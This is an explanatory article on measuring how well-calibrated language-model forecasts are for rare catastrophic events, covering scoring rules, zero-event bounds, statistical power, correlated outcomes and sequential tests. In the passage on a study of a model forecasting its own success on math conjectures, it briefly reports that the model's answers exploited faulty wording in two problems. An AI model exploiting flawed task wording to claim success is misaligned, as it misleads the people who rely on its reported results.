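# Measuring language model calibration on rare, high-stakes questions with few resolved outcomes

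## What calibration means, and why rare events are hard to check

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, about 2% of the events given a 2% probability should happen. Meteorologists can check their calibration within a season because they learn every day whether it rained. People now also ask large language models to forecast pandemics, wars, financial collapse and catastrophes that AI might cause. Most of these events will not happen even once during testing, so testers have hardly any outcomes to compare with the model's probabilities.

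The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophic risks, is a public example. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced it on 11 September 2026 in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and allows one model per family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute runs the exercise weekly, and the headline figure is the unweighted median of the four answers, which is the midpoint of the middle two.

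The central question is about a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity and has AI as its proximate cause. The institute also asks about a catastrophe of that size from any cause. For comparison, it has answers to similar questions from the human experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who were surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes that round.

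| Horizon | AI-caused: AIRO | AI-caused: experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Forecasts differ considerably between individual models. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave a probability of 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks for conditional forecasts. Under the condition that AI capabilities six months ahead would reach the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by an ensemble factor of 1.42.

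Waiting will do little to settle which of these numbers is right. If 2050 arrives without an AI-caused catastrophe, the odds between the two forecasts will shift by only about 6%, because Opus 5's forecast gave that outcome a probability of 98.5% and GPT-6 Astra's gave it 92.5%, a ratio of about 1.06. The 12-month figure is even harder to check. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.99% if AIRO's median is right and 99% if the true risk is a hundred times higher, so one such year could not distinguish between them. Weekly updates do not help much, since all the forecasts for 2050 share a single outcome.

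Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts from the same source. A single forecast of 6% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because an event that happens once or never has no frequency to compare it with. The spread from 1.5% to 7.5% also doesn't prove that any of the models is miscalibrated, since two calibrated forecasters with different information can give different probabilities for the same event. To test AIRO's numbers, an evaluator therefore has to check the same models' forecasts on resolved questions, and then argue that the result carries over to those numbers.

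### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

A resolved question is a forecasting question whose outcome is known, so the forecast can be scored. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event forecast as the probability that a question will resolve Yes under a stated criterion by a stated date, given only the information available before a decision time. This restriction on information matters more for language models than for people. If a model's training data already contain the outcome, the model can recall it instead of forecasting it, so a high score on that question is no evidence of forecasting ability.

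In an invented example, three forecasters each answer the same 1,000 questions about whether a particular country will suffer a banking crisis in a given year. All the questions have resolved, 20 of them Yes, so the base rate, which is how often events of this kind happen, is 2%.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Crises expected | Crises that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
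| Ben | 11% | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| Ben | 1% | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Carla | 33% | 100 | 33 | 11 |
| Carla | 3% | 900 | 27 | 9 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which countries are in danger. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Ben discriminates by picking out 100 countries where crises are eleven times as frequent as elsewhere, and his probabilities match the frequencies in both groups. Carla picks out the same 100 countries, so she discriminates exactly as well as Ben, but she expects 60 crises where 20 occur. A government that relied on her figures would set aside three times the reserves it needed.

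Ana's 2% depends on her reference class, the set of past cases she counted to get a base rate, which she may not have noticed choosing. Rich countries since 1950 and all countries since 1800 would have given her different figures. For banking crises, several possible classes contain many cases, and the argument is about which to use. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the obvious class is past catastrophes of that kind, and there are none. Anyone who uses a class that does contain cases, such as pandemics or the introduction of other dangerous technologies, has to argue that AI belongs in it.

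### Two scores

Evaluators usually want one number that reflects both calibration and discrimination. Write p for the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two common scores, for which lower is better in the form given here, are

Brier score: (p − y)²

Logarithmic score: −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The evaluator averages either score over all the questions. On the 1,000 banking questions, the average Brier scores are 0.0187 for Ben, 0.0196 for Ana and 0.0239 for Carla. The average logarithmic scores are in the same order, at 0.085, 0.098 and 0.107. Carla knows far more than Ana about where crises happen, but she scores worse because her inflated probabilities hurt her score more than her knowledge helps it.

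Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster does best, on its own expectation, by reporting the probability it believes. Let that belief be q. The expected scores then behave as follows:

Brier: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

The expected logarithmic score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has slope (p − q) / [p(1 − p)] with respect to p. This slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

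Reporting a probability higher or lower than the one the forecaster believes makes its expected score worse. This result assumes the forecaster is trying to get a good score. The two rules differ greatly in how heavily they penalize errors in probabilities close to zero.

### How a language model gives a probability

A human forecaster writes down a probability, but there are at least three ways to get one from a language model, and they may give different results.

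The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one and read the number in its answer. This is the stated probability, and it is what AIRO collects. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, does the same with the test bots it runs in its own tournaments. Each bot receives the question, the resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. Metaculus prompts it to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer, and then to give a probability between 0 and 100%. The bot generally does this five times, and Metaculus enters an aggregate of the five probabilities.

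A second way to get a probability from a language model is to use its token probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator with access to these values can ask a yes-or-no question and record the probability of "Yes". This number comes directly from the model's computation, but it is strictly the probability of a word, and rephrasing the question can change it even when the event is the same.

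The evaluator can also ask the yes-or-no question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the answer is "Yes". Counting is coarse when the probability is small, because a hundred samples can't yield a rate between zero and 1%. A model whose "Yes" rate was AIRO's 0.01% would answer "Yes" about once in 10,000 runs. A model that assigns an event a 5% probability may also reasonably answer "No" every time, since "No" is the better guess. Repeated sampling is better suited to estimating how often a model produces a harmful output, because the frequency of the output is then the quantity being measured and no forecast about the world is involved.

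### How well models forecast ordinary questions

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset questions" come automatically from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, economic indicators and share prices, and its "market questions" come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

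In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in about 41% of samples. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In a preliminary table for dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters' median.

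Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, called FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. If a question resolves Yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the professionals' probability. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which on yes-or-no questions amounts to putting about 18% less probability than the professionals on what happened. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −1.25 for Spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for Summer, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935; the two-sided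 p-value for Spring would be about 0.49. The change between the two seasons was well within chance (p = 0.784). The professionals' advantage is slightly larger in the individual rankings, where four of the ten beat every bot in Summer, down from nine in Spring.

A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one. De Neufville (2026) makes this point in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, even though he works with an AI forecasting company. He reads "parity" as "statistically indistinguishable" and likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches. ForecastBench's superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, and the institute bridges the gap with a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable with time. FutureEval avoids this problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same week, and it points to much the same conclusion,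 so the rough equality on ordinary questions looks real.

The ForecastBench result is limited support for AIRO's forecasts, although the Forecasting Research Institute cites it as a reason to take them seriously. The systems at parity are mostly specialised. Cassi's, for instance, breaks each question into sub-questions, filters the news it retrieves and combines several models, whereas AIRO uses general-purpose models that do their own searching. This gap may not last, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general models about six months behind the specialised systems in November. A forecaster can also score well by copying a market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared ForecastBench entrants with the market price they received along with each market question. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably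 beat it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. AIRO's questions have no comparable price. The closest substitute a web search can find is published expert opinion, which has not been tested against outcomes.

The kind of question matters more than either of these. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a sports database or a climate record can largely answer. Such questions are very different from those about emerging risks and problems with sparse data. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the argument, but FutureEval's questions support it. A third of the yes-or-no questions in the Spring round resolved Yes, and typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would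 deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Organisers have good reason to choose such questions, because they resolve quickly and forecasters disagree about them enough to be ranked.

Very improbable events of any consequence are therefore scarce in these contests, and an error about one would barely affect the result. The professionals and the bots shared 63 yes-or-no questions in Spring. If each had concerned an event with a true probability of 1%, there would have been a 53% chance that none of the events happened. If one question had asked about a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the professionals had said 0.01% and the bots 1%, the bots would have lost one point on that question for stating a probability a hundred times higher. Their average over the 99 questions would have changed by 0.01.

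## Work out what the outcomes can show before collecting them

Before any questions resolve, an evaluator can work out how likely the set is to reveal a calibration error. The calculation uses the number of questions, the probabilities the model is likely to state, and the size of the error the evaluator hopes to detect. For rare events, it often shows that a planned test is too small to detect even a tenfold error. Doing the calculation early leaves time to write more questions.

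### If no event happens

Suppose a model answers n questions about rare events, the outcomes are independent, each event has the same true probability p, and none of the events happens. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n independent questions resolves yes, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

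| Questions, no events | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples above 30. They were writing for surgeons who reported series of operations with no complications. Software often prints a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves 2.5% on each side and has an upper end of about 3.7/n.

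The same arithmetic applies to tests that count a model's harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs for a model that produces none on 520 prompts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still produce none on a set of that size 59% of the time.

If a forecasting model is tested on 300 questions and none of the events happen, the results rule out an average event rate above 1% at 95% confidence. They are consistent with true rates of both 0.9% and 0.01%, so they do not confirm a model's forecast of 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.01%, AIRO's figure for an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months, would take about 30,000 independent questions, all without an event.

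The bound also leaves out whatever the evaluator knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, rework a medical example. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time.

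Winkler and his co-authors then add a prior, a probability distribution for the risk before the data. Their prior has the old agent's risk as its mean and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, it lowers the upper bound from 1.8% to 0.11%. Priors that statisticians regard as neutral yield bounds anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8%. With no events in the data, the bound depends heavily on the prior, so an evaluator has to defend the choice. One defensible source is the record of similar questions that have produced events. Partial pooling uses this record by estimating several groups together.

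Treating the bound as an estimate is also a mistake. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is at the rule-of-three bound, the baby has about a 2% chance of having the disorder. The chance is about 5% with their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, so using the more cautious bound makes the disorder look less likely.

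### How many questions expose an error

An evaluator should decide in advance which counts of events would lead them to call the model miscalibrated. By convention, a calibrated model should fail this test at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that a model with a specified error fails it, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%.

Counts of rare, independent events closely follow the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is λ, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

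Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to each of 300 questions. If that probability is correct, the expected number of events is 0.3, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%, so one event is not enough to reject the model. The chance of two or more is 1 − e^(−0.3)(1 + 0.3), or 3.7%, so the evaluator can reject the model if two or more events occur. If the true probability is 1%, the expected number is 3, and the evaluator will reject the model with probability 1 − e^(−3)(1 + 3), or 80%.

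| Model says | Truth | Questions | Expected if model is right | Expected in truth | Reject if count is | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 300 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 or more | 3.7% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 300 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 5.0% | 74% |
| 1% | 2% | 900 | 9 | 18 | 15 or more | 4.1% | 79% |

The second row concerns a model that exaggerates a risk tenfold. Only a result of zero events can count against it, and about 300 is the smallest number of questions for which that result is significant at the 5% level. With 200 questions, zero events would occur 13% of the time even if the model's 1% forecasts were calibrated, so no outcome could show exaggeration at that level.

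Adding a few questions to the 300 lowers this test's power. Until there are 475 questions, the evaluator can still reject only if no events occur, and the chance of that falls with each added question, reducing the power from 74% to 62%. At 475, the evaluator can also reject after a single event, and the power jumps to 92%. The power is therefore worth computing for the exact number of questions planned.

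Telling a probability of 0.01% from 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, which gives expected counts of 0.3 and 3 events. Telling 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 90,000, thirty times as many, because detecting a twofold error requires larger expected counts, about 9 and 18. Power depends on the expected counts, so if the probabilities are ten times smaller, the same comparison takes ten times as many questions.

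At the other extreme is a single quiet year, which, as AIRO's 12-month forecasts showed, can hardly separate two small probabilities. The likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome on one view divided by its probability on the other, measures how little it adds. For AIRO's 0.04% for a catastrophe from any cause, against a true risk ten times higher, it is

(1 − 0.0004) / (1 − 0.004) = 1.004

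At this pace, it would take about 830 years without a catastrophe for the ratio to reach 20. A catastrophe would be more informative, favouring the higher figure by ten to one, but a test can't rely on one happening.

### When the stated probabilities differ

Models seldom state the same probability for every question. If the outcomes are independent and the model's probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are right, the number of events follows the Poisson-binomial distribution. Its mean is the sum of the probabilities and its variance is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A computer finds the full distribution by adding one question at a time:

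chance of k events = (earlier chance of k) × (1 − p) + (earlier chance of k − 1) × p

For three questions with forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20%, this gives a 75.24% chance of no events, 23.53% of one, 1.22% of two and 0.01% of three. Two events would count against the model at the 5% level, since two or more would occur only 1.23% of the time if the model were calibrated.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a model's forecasts of its own success. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and stated a probability for each. The same model family then worked on them until 1 September, and the researchers had every accepted solution formalized in the proof checker Lean.

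The main analysis excludes 13 entries. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, three did not state a clear true-or-false claim, and two had faulty wording that the model's answers exploited. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies 53.67 expected solutions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solutions expected | Solutions found |
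|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, nine or fewer solutions would have a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴. An evaluator could have stopped far sooner, because four straight failures on questions given a 61.7% chance of being solved would have a probability of 2%. Four outcomes can therefore be enough to reject probabilities this far off. The earlier examples needed 300 questions because their probabilities were near zero, where even a tenfold error changes the expected count by only a few events.

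The outcomes were not independent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the nine solutions represent about six separate successes. Khaitan and colleagues therefore warn against reading the tiny probability as a significance level. The results still show overconfidence, because even if the 87 problems carried only as much information as ten independent ones with one success among them, a calibrated model would do that badly only about 0.1% of the time.

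The evidence for discrimination is weaker. Among the 87 problems, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. For the 92 problems still open at the time of the forecasts, resampling related problems in blocks gave a 95% interval from 41% to 91%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The study also has no forecasts below 50%, so it doesn't test how the model handles small probabilities.

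A test on the total count can miss errors that cancel. A model that assigns 1% to each of 500 questions and 5% to each of another 500 predicts 30 events in total. It would pass even if every event had a true probability of 3%, because the expected total would still be 30. Testing the two groups separately would reveal the errors, but evaluators should choose groups before they see the outcomes, because the result can depend on the grouping. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a standard check in medicine, sorts forecasts into groups, usually ten, and compares expected with observed counts. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) reports that different reasonable groupings gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for a single method of predicting credit card defaults in Taiwan.

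Testing several groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Valentin (2026) notes in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false rejection about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten groups, each test would have to reach the 0.5% level, which few groups of rare events can do.

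Valentin also recommends one-sided tests where only one kind of error is dangerous. A robot near a cliff should fail if it is too sure of its position, but it can pass if it is too cautious. For catastrophe forecasts, the dangerous error is usually a probability that is too low, although exaggeration also does harm. An evaluator who wants to detect both errors should split the 5% significance level between the two directions. This would raise the minimum in the second row of the power table from about 300 questions to about 370.

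### Correlated outcomes

Rare events often happen together. A financial panic can cause banking crises in ten countries within a year, so ten questions about those countries are not ten independent tests. The calculations so far would overstate what such questions can show.

Suppose the questions fall into groups of m, and the outcomes of any two questions in the same group have correlation ρ. If each outcome has variance σ², the total for one group has variance

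mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the questions were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. For 300 questions in 30 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the effective sample size is about 107.

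With 107 independent questions, the power to detect a model that assigns 0.1% to events whose true probability is 1% would be about 29%, compared with 80% for 300 questions. The evaluator could restore the power to 80% with about 840 questions in groups of ten. Enlarging the groups would help less, because a group can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent questions, which is five here. Thirty groups therefore provide at most as much information as 150 independent questions, however many questions each group contains.

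The effective sample size is only a rough guide for rare events, because it corrects the variance of the event count but not the shape of its distribution. As an extreme example, suppose a model correctly assigns a probability of 1% to each of 300 questions, which fall into 30 groups of ten, and in each group either all ten events happen or none does. An evaluator who assumes the questions are independent will always conclude that this perfectly calibrated model is miscalibrated. There is a 74% chance that no events happen, in which case the evaluator concludes that the model's probabilities are too high. Otherwise at least ten events happen, and the evaluator concludes that the probabilities are too low.

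Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation in two benchmarks that test problem solving rather than calibration. For school mathematics problems that were variants of the same template, ρ was about 0.74. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 different ones raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only 51% of the time. For software tasks that shared a code repository, ρ was about 0.037. At these two values, 300 questions in groups of ten would be worth 39 and 225 independent questions respectively, so guessing ρ is not good enough.

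Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results before running the evaluation. When applied to ten randomly chosen public submissions to the software benchmark, the full calculation predicted the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories. A forecasting evaluator can use historical data instead, for instance by measuring how often banking crises in neighbouring countries have coincided. However, ρ should measure only the correlation between the parts of the outcomes that the forecasts leave unexplained. If a model already gives higher probabilities to countries that share a weak banking system, it has accounted for part of the clustering, so historical correlations among raw outcomes will tend to overstate ρ and make the plan cautious.

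Waiting to estimate ρ from the test itself is risky when there are few groups. Qiu tried the bootstrap, which recomputes the score many times on random resamples of whole groups. Its nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. They never covered it with one, because a single group contains no information about how much groups differ.

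### Error bars for very few events

Many evaluations report a proportion with error bars from the normal approximation, θ ± 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where θ is the observed share of events and n is the number of questions. If no events happen, the error bars have zero width, which implies certainty that the rate is zero. With one event in 300 questions, the interval runs from −0.32% to 0.99%, even though a rate can't be negative.

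Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated benchmarks to test the approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate and sample size, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave lower coverage.

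Rates near zero are much harder than this average suggests. If the true rate is 0.1%, 300 independent questions produce no event 74% of the time. The interval then contains only zero, so a nominal 95% interval misses the true rate in at least 74% of such tests.

Better intervals take one line of code. The Wilson interval contains the rates under which the observed share would be unsurprising. For one event in 300, it runs from 0.06% to 1.86%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least the stated coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. Its one-sided version gives the upper bounds in the first table. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand.

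A uniform prior is a reasonable default for a benchmark where a model might get any score, but a poor one for catastrophes, because it gives a 50% chance that the event is more likely than not. The contrast-agent example shows how much the prior matters when no event happens. A prior based on comparable events is easier to defend, but the evaluator should report how the result changes under other priors. If questions are correlated, the analysis also has to account for how they are grouped. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model that represented the groups was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. The usual correction for clustered standard errors gave too little coverage in small samples.

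### Tests that stay valid while outcomes arrive

All the tests so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance and looks at the results once. Rare-event questions resolve over months, and people will check the results as they come in. If they stop as soon as a p-value falls below 5%, the chance of a false alarm exceeds 5%, because each check is another chance for the p-value to fall that low by luck.

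E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. For a yes-or-no question with stated probability p, Henzi and colleagues use

E = q/p if the event happens, (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not

Here q is an alternative probability that the evaluator chooses before the outcome is known. If p is right, the average is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1. E is a likelihood ratio, like the one for the quiet year, with the alternative on top. It also has a reading as a bet: the evaluator starts with one unit of money, stakes it against the model at fair odds, and reinvests the proceeds. After n questions the capital is

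E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₙ

Nobody can expect to gain by betting against a calibrated forecaster. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) use this fact in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. If the forecasts are calibrated, the product of the bets' payoffs per unit staked has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α, no matter how often the evaluator checks. At the 5% level, the evaluator can stop and reject the forecasts as miscalibrated as soon as the product reaches 20.

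Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1% to the event in every question, and the evaluator bets as if the probability were 1%. Each event multiplies the evaluator's capital by 10, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. If events happen on questions 60 and 150, the capital changes as follows.

| After question | Events so far | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0.59 |
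| 60 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 149 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 150 | 2 | 26.2 |

The evaluator can reject the model's probabilities at question 150. If the second event had come after question 179, the capital would have shrunk too much for two events to bring it to 20. The fixed test on 300 questions rejects on two events regardless of when they occur. Over 300 questions with a true rate of 1%, the betting test has about 66% power and the fixed test has 80%. However, the evaluator can stop the betting test early or continue it past 300 questions without invalidating the result.

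The evaluator can test for exaggerated probabilities by betting on a q below p. If the model's probability is 1% on every question, a bet on 0.1% brings E to 20 after 332 questions without an event, compared with 300 in the fixed test. An evaluator who suspects either error can run both bets with half the money on each, since the average of two e-values is also an e-value. The choice of q may depend on earlier outcomes but never on the current one. If the model gives an event a probability of exactly zero and it happens, E becomes infinite for any q above zero, and the evaluator can reject calibration at once.

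Multiplying e-values is valid only when each forecast is correct given the outcomes already counted. Questions that resolve together and share a cause break this condition. Averaging their e-values within each group and then multiplying across successive groups is safe, because an average of e-values is valid however the questions depend on each other. But with averaging, one event in a group of ten multiplies the capital by only about 1.9, instead of 9.2.

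Overlapping forecasts raise the same difficulty. If a model makes a new 12-month forecast every week, 51 earlier forecasts are still open when it makes the next one. Arnold and colleagues sort such forecasts into 52 streams, so that each question resolves before the next one in its stream starts. They multiply within streams and average across them. Stopping at any moment is still not valid with this average, because partial news about the open questions could influence the decision to stop.

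*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two remedies. The first changes the stopping rule. In Arnold and colleagues' version, the evaluator averages the highest capital each stream has reached and, for 52 streams, rejects when this average reaches about 215 instead of 20. The second, from Henzi and Ziegel's *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), multiplies the capital by the worst result that an open bet could still produce. For a bet on 1% against a stated 0.1%, that factor is 0.991, so the correction barely lowers the capital. For a bet on 0.1% against a stated 1%, it is 0.1, so the capital has to reach 200 instead of 20.

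Neither remedy restores the power lost by splitting the forecasts. Evidence from two events in different streams is no longer multiplied together, and with the other 50 streams near 1, the two events raise the average only to about 1.3. An evaluator who wants to monitor results as they arrive should therefore prefer questions with short, non-overlapping periods, even if the forecasts of most interest cover a year or more.

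## Build a question set that contains enough rare events

A test with an expected count of 0.3 events will usually contain none, so the evaluator needs a question set with a higher expected count. The evaluator can ask about many places and periods, lower the threshold for what counts as an event, or ask about near misses or the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. But each of these options moves the test further from the event of interest.

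### Many places, short periods and lower thresholds

A country with a 0.1% monthly risk of a coup will have one about every 83 years. If 190 countries had that risk, a single year would provide 2,280 country-months and about 2.3 coups. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses similar data for war, with one entry for every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of the 303,814 entries, 1,042 (0.34%) are pairs at war. A single war of five countries against five fills 25 entries in a year, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 1,042.

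ForecastBench already does something similar for armed conflict. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its two question templates. In the first, the question is whether a country will have more conflict events of a given type in a 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the preceding 360, and in the second, whether it will have more than ten times as many as that average plus one. The second template produces questions about rare surges from the same data, so resolving them takes no extra work.

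Lowering the threshold gives a test more events, because epidemics that kill 1,000 people are far more common than epidemics that kill 10 million. But a model can be right about small epidemics and badly wrong about large ones. Suppose its forecasts imply that epidemics become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, when they actually become only three times rarer. Even if its forecast for 1,000 deaths is exact, its forecast for 10 million will be about 120 times too low. Asking questions at several thresholds at least shows whether the error grows with severity.

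### Near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has counted near misses since 1979. Damage to a reactor core is too rare to track directly, so the NRC uses its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to look for events that could have led to it. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that a committee that reviewed the first large study of reactor risk recommended this approach in 1978, and that the NRC set up the programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

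The process starts with reports that plant operators must file by law, for example when a safety system fails. Reviewers screen the reports against written criteria, and analysts then use a risk model of the plant to estimate how close the event came to core damage. If the event could have started an accident, as a loss of outside power could, they calculate the probability of core damage given what happened. If a backup system was out of order but was not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold at one in a million for a precursor, one in 10,000 for an "important" precursor, and one in 1,000 for a "significant" one.

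In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its backup generators started. The analysts put the probability of core damage at four in a million. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists this event among ten precursors for the year. Nine came from 165 operators' reports, 24 of which passed the first screening, and one came from an inspection. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant had a higher probability of core damage, six in a million, but did not count as a precursor because the NRC applies a higher threshold to such events at plants where a routine loss of cooling equipment is itself riskier.

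A count of near misses can be a poor measure of risk. Two of the 74 precursors the programme found from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk, so an evaluator should also ask about severity. The rate of severe core damage estimated from precursors fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1969–79 to 0.16 in 1980–81. Sattison attributes the fall to safer plants, but warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC has repeatedly changed its selection rules and risk models.

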